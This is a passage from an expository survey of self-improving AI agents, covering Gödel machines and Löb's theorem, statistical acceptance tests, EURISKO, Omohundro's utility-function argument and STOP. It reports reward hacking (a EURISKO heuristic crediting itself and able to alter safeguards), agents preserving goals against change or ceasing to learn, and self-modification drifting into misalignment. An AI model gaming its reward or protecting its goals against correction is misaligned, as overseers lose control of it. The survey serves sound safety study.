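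Rewrites that keep the searcher, and so let the machine go on improving itself, look much harder to justify. Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is one of these. The main benefit of such rewrites would be finding later ones sooner, but this helps only if the later rewrites are good, and the machine can't show that in general without trusting its own axioms.

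Löb's theorem doesn't contradict the Global Optimality Theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine's designers make that assumption from outside the system, and Löb's theorem only prevents the machine from proving it.

### Partial repairs and their costs

The simplest repair gives each version a weaker system than the last. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven such rewrites, the agent reaches $T_0$ and can justify no more this way.

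A more promising repair comes from a 2013 result by Fallenstein, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the next for statements of a certain form. These statements assert that some computable property holds at every time step, such as "the AI hasn't destroyed the world by step $\ell$, for any $\ell$". Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of expected utilities into this form. They give later rewards smaller weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum. If every utility $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1, action $a$ is at least as good as the default $d$ exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$:

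$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,u_t(a) \;+\; \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\;\ge\;\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,u_t(d)$$

The left side is the utility $a$ gets up to step $m$, plus the most it could get afterwards. The right side is the utility the default gets up to step $n$. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are all computable fractions, a program can check each instance, and the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

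This repair works only for agents with computable, discounted utilities. It also doesn't help with statements of other forms, such as "the button will get pressed eventually", which no single time step could refute. And Fallenstein and Soares couldn't extend their proof to the Gödel machine, because a Gödel machine that doesn't rewrite itself keeps running a searcher that it can't prove consistent.

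Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2013, and Fallenstein found that their system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The obstacle also applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for them in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

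*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears if the agent holds its belief in its own logic outside that logic. The agent can't prove that its proofs are reliable, but it has to believe they are to act on them, and it can extend the same belief to another agent's proofs. Mathematicians behave much like this. But the procrastination argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning, so it may well apply to an agent with this belief.

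One could also give up full self-modification. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling agents, said they would be more excited about research that keeps some level of the learning algorithm fixed and lets everything below it become very powerful. Most code-editing agents built since 2023 work roughly this way, with an outer loop that the agent can't edit.

How much this matters depends on whether real agents will rely on proofs about their successors. MIRI thought agents were unlikely to rely entirely on such proofs, but defended the work as the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor. An agent that keeps edits because they raise a test score doesn't need to establish that its axioms are sound, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for it.

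### The missing axioms

Schmidhuber argues that designers can formalize any assumptions about the environment, since otherwise scientists couldn't write papers about those assumptions. But the safest assumptions, such as that some computable process generates the inputs, imply very little about whether a given rewrite will increase the machine's expected utility. A more detailed description of the environment makes proofs easier to find but is more likely to contain mistakes.

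Suppose a coding agent adds "rerun the tests before finishing" to its own prompt. To prove that this edit raises expected utility, a Gödel machine would need axioms about which bugs people will report and what will count as fixing them. It would also have to predict how the language model will respond to the longer prompt. The hardware axioms completely describe the arithmetic that makes up the model, and the machine can find out how the model responds to a particular prompt by running it. But nobody knows a law that links an edit to the model's behaviour on all the prompts it hasn't seen yet.

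Such laws can't always come from the code itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves that no algorithm can produce, for every pair of programs, a finite list of test inputs such that if the programs agree on the list, they agree on every input. If two programs differ, a search will eventually find an input that separates them, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends. The theorem doesn't apply to a network with a limited input length because it has finitely many possible inputs, although there are far too many to try.

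The machine is also part of the world it has to describe. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include an equally detailed model of the agent, as big as the agent itself. A Gödel machine can store its own source code, but not a model of everything around it at that level of detail, so its axioms have to simplify, and any simplification may be wrong in a way that matters.

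AI systems in 2026 find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and proof-checking programs such as Lean verify them line by line. Such a system would search for proofs much better than Schmidhuber's enumeration of short programs. It would help when a proof justifying a rewrite exists but the machine is too slow to find it. But a proof only establishes what the axioms already imply. Mathematicians start from axioms that they broadly accept, whereas a target theorem needs premises about users, bugs and networks that nobody has written down. If those premises were false, a stronger prover would just justify bad rewrites sooner. It also wouldn't get around Löb's theorem, which limits which statements have proofs at all.

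### The implementation work

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing a Gödel machine at IDSIA, a Swiss AI lab. By 2011 they had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) to run one. Steunebrink described the project in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His design adds a scheduler that divides time between the policy and the proof searcher. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

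The virtual machine is part of a programming system called Sleight. A program running on it can inspect and change its own code, its variables and its call stack (the record of which functions are in progress). Sleight divides the work into very small blocks and allows interruptions between them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A process can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

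Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but the proof side was much less advanced. He was still encoding a formal description of how the system runs, which a Gödel machine needs for its hardware axioms, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they would have to reason about running code that includes the prover itself. He doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm" and then leave it to run, and expected that people would have to test and correct such systems as they grew.

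### EURISKO and the success-story algorithm

Long before this, two systems changed themselves based on experience, without any proofs. Lenat's EURISKO stored each heuristic, or rule of thumb, as a unit with named slots, one of which held a number for its worth. These numbers helped determine what the program worked on next. Heuristics had the same format as the concepts they operated on, so they could also operate on each other. For example, if a heuristic usually wasted time but was occasionally very valuable, another could produce a narrower version of it.

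Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a naval-style space war game and won the American national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

The worths were easy to exploit. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. This was an early case of reward hacking. The heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including safeguards, so Lenat moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Another heuristic led the program to start deleting all machine-made heuristics, but luckily that heuristic was one of the first deleted.

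EURISKO didn't compute the expected utility of its actions. It looks a little like an explicit utility maximizer because numerical scores influenced its choices, but those scores were for heuristics and concepts rather than outcomes.

Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm in the 1990s. It saves whatever each of the learner's changes to itself overwrites, and at certain checkpoints it compares reward rates. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$, and the surviving changes began at times $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$, the algorithm requires

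$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again.

Suppose a learner has earned 100 units by step 1,000. It made one change at step 400, when its total was 20, and another at step 800, when its total was 70. It has averaged 0.100 units per step since the start, 0.133 since the first change and 0.150 since the second. Each rate is higher than the one before, so both changes stay. By step 1,200 it has earned only 15 more units, and the rates are 0.096, 0.119 and 0.113. The algorithm undoes the second change, because the rate since that change is now lower than the rate since the first, and keeps the first.

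Each comparison covers everything that has happened since a change, so an early change gets credit for making later ones possible. The learner also influences when the comparisons happen, and it can learn to wait until it has enough data. But a change can survive through luck or because the environment became easier, and reversing a change doesn't undo what the learner has since done to the world.

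### Statistical tests in place of proofs

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to control the role of luck. Their framework, SGM, accepts a rewrite only with statistical evidence that it raises a chosen score. It first freezes the candidate, then draws fresh test cases and runs both the candidate and the current version on them. Let $X_i$ be the candidate's score minus the current version's on case $i$, which lies between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, SGM computes

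$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. This works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and keeps betting a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate. If the candidate is no better on average, the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. SGM therefore accepts the candidate when $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

Running many tests raises the chance that a change passes by luck, so SGM divides an overall error budget $\delta$ among the tests. One option is to give attempt $k$ the level $\alpha_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$. These levels never add up to more than $\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ there is at most a 5% chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement.

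The standard of evidence rises steeply with the number of attempts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each case that only the candidate solves multiplies $E_n$ by 1.5. On the first attempt, $E_n$ has to reach 40, which takes ten such cases in a row. On the tenth, it has to reach 2,200, which takes nineteen.

SGM avoids the Löbian obstacle because no version has to rely on another's reasoning. All versions take the same tests, and the agent can't edit the evaluator, the test data or the error budget. SGM also needs no detailed axioms about the world, only the assumption that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the score is meant to cover. Unlike the Gödel machine, SGM doesn't compare a rewrite with everything it might find later, so Wu and colleagues give up the claim of global optimality.

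The experiments by Wu and colleagues are small. In one, they ran a program 2,000 times, and in each run it adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the program accepted any change that passed a quick check on eight cases, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With SGM, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but SGM needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change, with no overall budget, also accepted no unhelpful changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

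In another experiment, SGM supervised the training of an image classifier. The first proposal lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. Of 25,000 test draws, the new version alone was right on 3,941 and the old version alone on 954, so SGM accepted the change. The second proposal had looked slightly better during development, but the new version alone was right on 401 draws and the old version alone on 405, so SGM rejected it. The system worked as intended, but lowering the learning rate partway through training is routine and hardly amounts to an agent rewriting its own program. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues treat their earlier and longer training runs as exploratory because the records don't establish valid certificates.

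A fixed error budget can also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any single attempt is bounded, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. It runs out of error budget, much as the agent that starts with $T_7$ runs out of formal systems.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested two versions of SGM on agents that edit the scaffold around a fixed language model, including its memory and workflow. Each version had 30 runs of 30 rounds. One version accepted no edits, and the other accepted three across all 30 runs.

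Gao and colleagues propose a looser rule, TRUST, which allows some bad edits but limits their expected share of accepted edits. With the settings they used, it guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted edits lower the true score by 10 percentage points or more. This guarantee is weak, and it depends on an assumption about how much reusing test cases biases the results. In practice, only 2.8% of the edits TRUST accepted failed to improve the score on held-out tests, compared with 45.6% for a greedy rule that kept any edit with a higher validation score. Yet the greedy rule's final gain was only about a point smaller, averaging 23.6 points across the six combinations of model and benchmark, against 24.8 for TRUST.

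## Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems write out their utility function

The designers of a Gödel machine write its utility function, and the designers of its statistical successors choose the score that a rewrite must raise. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company worked on self-improving AI, argued that a capable enough system would write its own utility function, even if its designers had left its goals implicit in the code. He made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), written for a conference in early 2008. In a companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement leads systems to an architecture from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

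If Omohundro's argument works, it is the best reason to think that self-rewriting agents become explicit utility maximizers, because their starting design would hardly matter. He applies the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and evolutionary algorithms.

### The argument step by step

1. A system that pursues a goal and can predict the effects of its actions can also predict the effects of editing itself. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would help it for the rest of its life, so it has a strong reason to look for such edits.
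2. An edit that accidentally changed its goals would do great harm, judged by the goals it has now. Later versions will edit themselves too, so the system needs to make sure that their edits also serve its present goals.
3. Later edits are unlikely to preserve goals that exist only implicitly in a complicated program. The system therefore has a reason to work out what its goals are and state them explicitly.
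4. Goals conflict. A chess robot that also plays checkers has to decide how much time to give each game, and one way to do so is to assign numbers to outcomes. Those numbers are a utility function.
5. A system whose choices don't fit any utility function has what Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, situations in which it uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. A self-improving system will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them, which leaves it choosing as if it maximized expected utility.
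6. Once the function is written down, the system will protect it, for instance by keeping copies in several places and checking them for errors.

Evolution and market competition also remove wasteful behaviour, but only in situations that come up. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month. Its species had not evolved around shiny bumpers, so nothing had removed the weakness. A system that can read its own code could look for such weaknesses before anything triggers them, so Omohundro expects self-improvement to go further than evolution has.

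Omohundro makes two different claims. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) presents the expected utility theorem as a claim about behaviour, saying that an agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of something, or others can exploit it. An agent could behave this way without a utility function anywhere in its code. The второй claim is about the code itself. The abstract of "The Basic AI Drives" predicts that self-improving systems will "clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions", and in the talk Omohundro calls the utility function "critical to have explicitly represented". *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of his forecast, also takes him to mean that a chess computer would replace its goal with a utility function.

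Omohundro did predict explicit utility maximizers, but the theorem about wasted resources supports only his claim about how these systems behave. His argument that they will write out their utility function depends on their need to preserve their goals through later edits.

### A preference cycle and two ways to repair it

Omohundro's main example of a vulnerability is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives in circles, using up time and fuel.

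Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 dollars. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, a dollar to swap C for B, and a dollar to swap B for A. It has A again, but only 7 dollars. After two more rounds it has 1 dollar left.

Suppose the agent can edit its own code and notices the problem. One way to fix it is to adopt a full utility function. The agent might value A at 6 dollars, B at 3 and C at 1, and accept a swap only if the gain in value is more than the price. If it starts with A, it refuses every swap. If it starts with C, it may pay to move up to B and then A, but it never repeats the cycle.

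This repair overrides one of the agent's preferences, since the agent used to prefer C to A. It could equally have kept that preference and dropped one of the other two, and the cycle gives no basis for choosing which to drop. The numbers also determine the agent's preferences about gambles, which the cycle did not. A coin toss between A and C now has an expected value of 3.5, so the agent prefers it to getting B for certain.

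The other repair is for the agent to keep a list of every option it has swapped away and refuse to take any of them back. Starting with A, it pays a dollar for C, then a dollar for B, and then refuses A. It has lost 2 dollars and can't lose any more. With $n$ options, it can lose at most $n-1$ dollars.

The second repair takes a few lines of code and doesn't produce a maximizer. The program still compares options in pairs and now also checks a list. It doesn't assign numbers to outcomes or calculate averages, and it can't rank B against a coin toss between A and C.

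The rule has drawbacks, though. The agent has paid 2 dollars and ended up with B, when it started with A and prefers A to B. Which option it ends up with depends on which swaps it is offered, and the list of options it can't return to keeps growing. The rule also blocks sensible swaps when circumstances change. For example, an agent that trades its umbrella for sunglasses in the morning can't trade back when it starts to rain. Its designers could treat an umbrella in the rain as a different option from an umbrella in the sun. But if they draw such distinctions too freely, A on Tuesday counts as different from A on Monday, and the agent can start losing money again.

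Omohundro considers choices under uncertainty a more important source of vulnerability than cycles. Suppose an agent thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and also, inconsistently, a 60% chance of not winning. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Whatever happens, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1. The agent can fix this by making its probabilities add up to 1, or by refusing any set of bets that is certain to lose money. As with cycles, it can remove the loss without writing a utility function.

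### What coherence arguments prove

Philosophers call arguments of this kind coherence arguments. The theorems behind them usually start from axioms about preferences. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls an agent rational if it satisfies six such axioms, including transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences, and completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Omohundro saw that nobody could assume an AI with a complicated history would obey such axioms, so he tried to show that violating them always leaves the AI worse off.

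The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent prefers eleven games of chess to ten, but has no settled preference between either of these and an evening of checkers. The agent isn't indifferent, because if it were, adding one more game of chess would make it prefer the chess. It could swap eleven games for the checkers and then the checkers for ten games, which would leave it worse off. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, because it gave up eleven games earlier. It loses nothing and its preferences still have gaps, so no utility function represents them.

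Thornley's policy also does better than the list of forbidden options in the dollar example. An agent that starts with A pays 1 dollar for C, which it prefers to A. It then refuses B, because B is worse than the A it gave up, so it pays only once.

Omohundro's reply comes from his treatment of systems whose parts have different goals. His example is a couple who use up their free time arguing about what to do with it. Both would be better off with a compromise, and Omohundro thinks parts of a mind are under similar pressure to agree on a single utility function. If an agent's preferences have gaps because its parts disagree, self-editing might close them. Yet he allows that some structures may support a lasting diversity of preferences. A compromise on how to spend an evening also falls far short of ranking every possible outcome.

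Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against the inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argued that the theorem is too easy to satisfy, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches forever maximizes a function that rewards twitching, and the driver who circles between three cities wastes nothing if the driver enjoys the trip. For any policy, one can define a utility function that is highest exactly when the latest action is the one the policy would choose. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to show that an agent can bring about any change in its policy by changing its utility function.

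The theorem yields predictions only if we assume something about what the agent values. A participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, an online discussion of Omohundro's paper, defends the paper by starting with simple goals, many of which lead to similar behaviour. Another replies that neither humans nor other existing agents have simple goals in this sense. Shah still thought it likely that advanced AI would pursue goals, partly because people want to achieve theirs. But that is a reason to expect designers to build such systems, and has little to do with agents editing their own code.

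In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales reconstructs the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore behave as if it maximized expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only how the AI behaves.

### Separating the goal from the rest of the program

Omohundro assumes that a rational agent represents its preferences with a utility function and its beliefs with a separate probability distribution. This assumption fits a Gödel machine, whose utility axioms take up an identifiable part of its memory, and a chess program with a scoring function. Such an agent can find its goal, copy it and check that the copy is correct.

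A learned core has no separate part that holds its utility function. Training adjusts the same weights to store facts, skills, habits and whatever goals the network has, and doesn't necessarily keep them separate. To write out its utility function, the agent would first have to find one among billions of weights. If the network acts on different considerations in different situations, there may be no single function to find.

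The agent could try to get around this by adding a utility function to its scaffold, but the learned core would still choose its actions. The function would affect a choice only when the core called it and followed the result. To change all of the agent's choices, the function would need control over every action, and the core would have to choose to give it that control.

An agent can also make its goal explicit without writing a utility function. A coding agent might add a line to its prompt such as "fix the bug without breaking other features". This gives later versions a goal, but it doesn't specify how many broken features one fixed bug is worth. Omohundro moves from stating goals to assigning numbers because goals conflict. A language model can manage without the numbers because it can weigh conflicting instructions case by case, though not always consistently.

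The person who opened the online discussion asks why a program that just happens to make intelligent decisions, with no explicit goals in its design, would have any reason to stabilize goals. One reply is that an agent's future design is part of the world it influences, so an agent that steers the world towards something should steer its own successors the same way. Participants also distinguish preserving a goal from specifying it. An agent can build a successor that shares its goals without ever writing them down, just as somebody can construct a composite number without listing its factors.

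The obvious way for a modern agent to preserve its goals is to copy them. If it edits only its scaffold and leaves its weights alone, any goals in the weights carry over without anyone having to describe them. The scaffold can still change how the agent acts on those goals, and copying doesn't help an agent that needs to replace its weights. An explicit statement of the goals might be useful then, though a large set of examples of good behaviour might work better.

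### The cost of calculating expected utility

Omohundro expects real systems only to approximate full rationality, and to concentrate their computing power where it matters most. He accepts in the paper that full rationality will usually take too much computation. In his conference talk he says that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive".

The computation needed to evaluate every plan rises very quickly with the length of the plan. An agent that has ten options at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. Evaluating a billion per second, it would need about 3,000 years, even ignoring uncertainty about their outcomes.

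*Minds Making Minds* (2011), a later presentation from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, makes the weaker conjecture that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind their computing resources allow. This seems more plausible, but it doesn't predict a written utility function. A good approximation might be a list of rules or a trained network, and either can be much faster than comparing expected values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly challenges the assumption that human choice approximately maximizes expected utility, partly because human thinking has limited resources.

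An agent could even remove its utility function to become more efficient. Omohundro mentions that a system might delete rarely used parts of a large utility function to free storage, though he considers this unlikely because utility functions tend to be small. Saving computing time is probably the stronger reason. An agent that has worked out the best response to a common situation can store the response and skip the calculation, much as the Gödel machine in the lever environment ends up as a loop that only presses the lever.

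*Autonomous Systems Will Be Approximately Rational* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) argues that designers will want their systems to be rational. Because lives are at stake, the designer of a missile-defence system will want it to choose consistently, and so will build it to maximize expected utility. That may well be true, but it explains how humans come to write utility functions, so it doesn't support the claim that self-editing agents write their own.

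### The risk of writing the goal down wrongly

An agent that writes out its utility function may get it wrong, which is a risk for the agent as well as for its designers. Omohundro's chess robot has a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If the robot writes its goal as "make this register as big as possible", its later versions can increase the number and stop playing, which defeats the goal the robot started with. Omohundro answers that the function should refer to what the agent wants to happen in the world. That is the right kind of function, but an agent whose goals are implicit may find it hard to write.

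If the written utility function contains a mistake, protecting the function makes the mistake worse, because every later version preserves it. An implicit goal may drift a little with each edit, but later versions can also drift back or notice that something is wrong.

Writing the goal down is worth the risk only if the agent would otherwise lose more to drift. Suppose that each edit to an agent with an implicit goal loses 1% of the remaining value of its future, and that writing the goal down would stop the drift but has a 20% chance of losing everything. After 10 edits, the implicit goal retains about 90% of the value, compared with an expected 80% for the written one. The written goal has the higher expected value only from the 23rd edit onward. After 100 edits, the implicit goal retains only 37%, so an agent that expects to edit itself many times has a much stronger reason to write its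 goal down. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for agents that edit themselves often, lose a lot of their goal each time, and can describe it accurately. It is weaker for an agent with a frozen learned core, which has little drift to prevent and would have difficulty describing its goal.

Waiting is also dangerous. The online discussion quotes a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift somewhat. In this forecast, once the AI can guarantee its edits, its values freeze forever, including any changes the drift produced.

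### When a perfect maximizer keeps its utility function

The last step of Omohundro's argument, that an agent will protect a utility function it already has, is the part that researchers have formalized best. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will use next. A realistic agent, the kind that keeps its original goal, values an action $a_t$ as

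$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for this step under the current utility function, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of the future, judged by the current function, if the agent follows its next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. A hedonistic agent scores each step with $u_{t+1}$ instead of $u_t$, and an ignorant agent replaces $\pi_{t+1}$ with its present policy $\pi$.

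These small differences change the outcome. Suppose the chess agent can set its utility to 1 forever and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The agent averages 0.6 per step if it plays properly, but 0.1 after the edit, because it no longer has a reason to choose good moves.

| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | makes the edit |
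| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | about 1 | refuses the edit |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent will preserve its goals, as Omohundro predicted, only if it can anticipate the effects of its edits and judges them by its current utility function, as a Gödel machine does.

The result applies only to actions the agent takes, so a later version may have a bad policy for situations it will never reach. Protecting the current utility function can also cause problems. If the agent learns its goal gradually from experience, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it no longer learns, because later lessons might change the goal. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions often lowers the expected score.

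Omohundro lists three cases in which an agent might change its utility function, and the model by Everitt and colleagues excludes all of them. In one case, the function refers to itself. For example, an agent's utility might be the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero. The model excludes this case by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the agent's edits. In another case, the agent deletes part of the function to save space, but storage uses no resources in the model.

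The remaining case involves other agents. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, a rival could steal 30, and fighting back would use up another 20. The rival knows that once the theft has happened, fighting back would only leave the agent worse off by its present utility function. If the agent adds a term that values revenge and can prove to the rival that it has done so, the rival may leave it alone, and the agent would keep 100 units instead of 70. The model excludes this case by assuming that the environment doesn't react to the agent's edits.

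The theorem also assumes that the agent already maximizes a utility function. It can support the claim that such an agent would keep its function, but not the claim that an agent without a utility function would write one.

### How small imperfections can grow

The reassuring result for realistic agents requires perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents with any of four imperfections: they sometimes choose a suboptimal action, their goals don't fully match human values, their model of the environment is inaccurate, or they give the future the wrong weight. If such an agent can modify itself, its performance can deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts out aligned with human values can gradually become misaligned.

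Discounting explains how a small tolerance for error can do this much damage. With $\gamma$ still at 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10. If an agent accepts any action whose value is within 0.1 of the best, and doesn't modify itself, it applies the same tolerance at every step. Its total loss is then at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so it always gets at least 9 of the possible 10.

With self-modification, the agent could install a policy that acts perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing. At the first step, the discounted loss is only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance, so the agent accepts the edit. At step 45 the loss is the full 10, but the agent has already replaced the version of itself that would have rejected a loss that large.

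The same can happen to a written utility function. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent treats changing its utility function as another way to change its future policy. If it accepts edits within a small margin of the best, it could replace its function with one that leads to the same actions for 44 steps and bad ones after that, even though it judged the change by the original function.

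## STOP and SICA: language models that edit the program around them

Omohundro's argument concerns agents that understand their own code well enough to improve it, and in 2007 nobody had built one. By 2023 GPT-4 could write working Python, so researchers could give it a program and ask for a better one. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did this with a short program that improves other programs. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP as a minimal form of the self-improvement loop.

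### A program that improves programs

Zelikman and colleagues call this short program an improver. It takes a utility function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution that should score higher:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

In STOP's experiments, the solutions are also programs. The seed improver, which the researchers designed, gives the model the current solution and a description of the utility function, and prompts it for several better versions. It then runs the utility function on each version and returns the highest-scoring one.

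Since the improver is a program, it can also serve as the solution. This requires a utility function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score that an improver's solutions reach over a set $D$ of training tasks, which they call the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Suppose one improver's solutions to five training tasks score 0.60, 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.50. Its meta-utility is the mean of these scores, 0.60. A second improver, whose solutions score 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, has a meta-utility of 0.68 and is better by this measure.

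In each round of STOP, the current improver works on its own source code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In the first round, the seed improver prompts the model for rewrites of itself, tests each one on the training tasks and returns the one with the highest meta-utility. This rewrite becomes $I_1$, which produces its successor in the second round. A round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

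STOP can rewrite only the improver's code. The model's weights, the tasks, their utility functions and the loop that counts the rounds stay fixed. The acceptance rule, "keep the candidate with the highest meta-utility", is part of the improver, so a rewrite can change it, and the loop accepts whatever the improver returns. A Gödel machine can also rewrite its proof check, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. STOP requires no such proof, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that one bad rewrite can lead to further deterioration.

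The STOP paper says that STOP isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. *MMLA-RSI* (2026) distinguishes whether the model changes from whether the improvement procedure is recursive. STOP's procedure is recursive, since each improver produces the next one.

### Results with stronger and weaker models

The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 labelled strings of ten bits and must predict the labels of 20 new ones. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in a hidden set of positions, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, for example, a string with 1s at positions 2 and 9 and a 0 at position 5 gets the label 0. About 5% of the labels are wrong. Random guessing gets about half of the predictions right.

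With GPT-4, the seed improver's solutions were right about 61% of the time. Accuracy on fresh instances, averaged across five runs, then rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. A single run could get worse from one round to the next, partly because an improver that is better at the parity task isn't necessarily better at rewriting itself.

Average accuracy fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. In some runs, most of the rewrites made the improver worse, and the best-scoring candidate accidentally returned every solution unchanged. Such an improver also returns itself unchanged when applied to its own code, so the run could make no further progress. Mixtral's accuracy fell more slowly because many of its edits were small and mostly harmless, such as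 better documentation.

Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had done well on the parity task after four rounds and ran it unchanged on five new tasks. While rewriting the improver, the model had seen only a template with gaps where the task would go, so it had no direct way to tailor the code to parity.

| Task | Starting solution | With the seed improver | With the rewritten improver |
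|---|---|---|---|
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| 3-SAT (making a logical formula true) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The rewritten improver did better on all five. It requests candidates at three temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's output is), stores the scores it has already computed, and returns the best candidate overall. Some of the gain may come simply from choosing from three batches of candidates.

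There is also a theorem about how well an improver's training score predicts its performance on new tasks from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by less than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

for every improver of up to $l$ characters, where $n$ is the number of independent training tasks and $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the alphabet. For improvers of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, keeping the difference below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 460,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of one task, so the results in the table are much better evidence that the improvement carries over.

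### The search methods that GPT-4 wrote

GPT-4 mostly rewrote how the improver searches. It proposed several standard optimization methods and wrote code for them, though STOP didn't select all of them:

- Beam search was the most common. In one version, the improver requests ten solutions, keeps the best three, requests five refinements of each of those at a lower temperature, and returns the best result.
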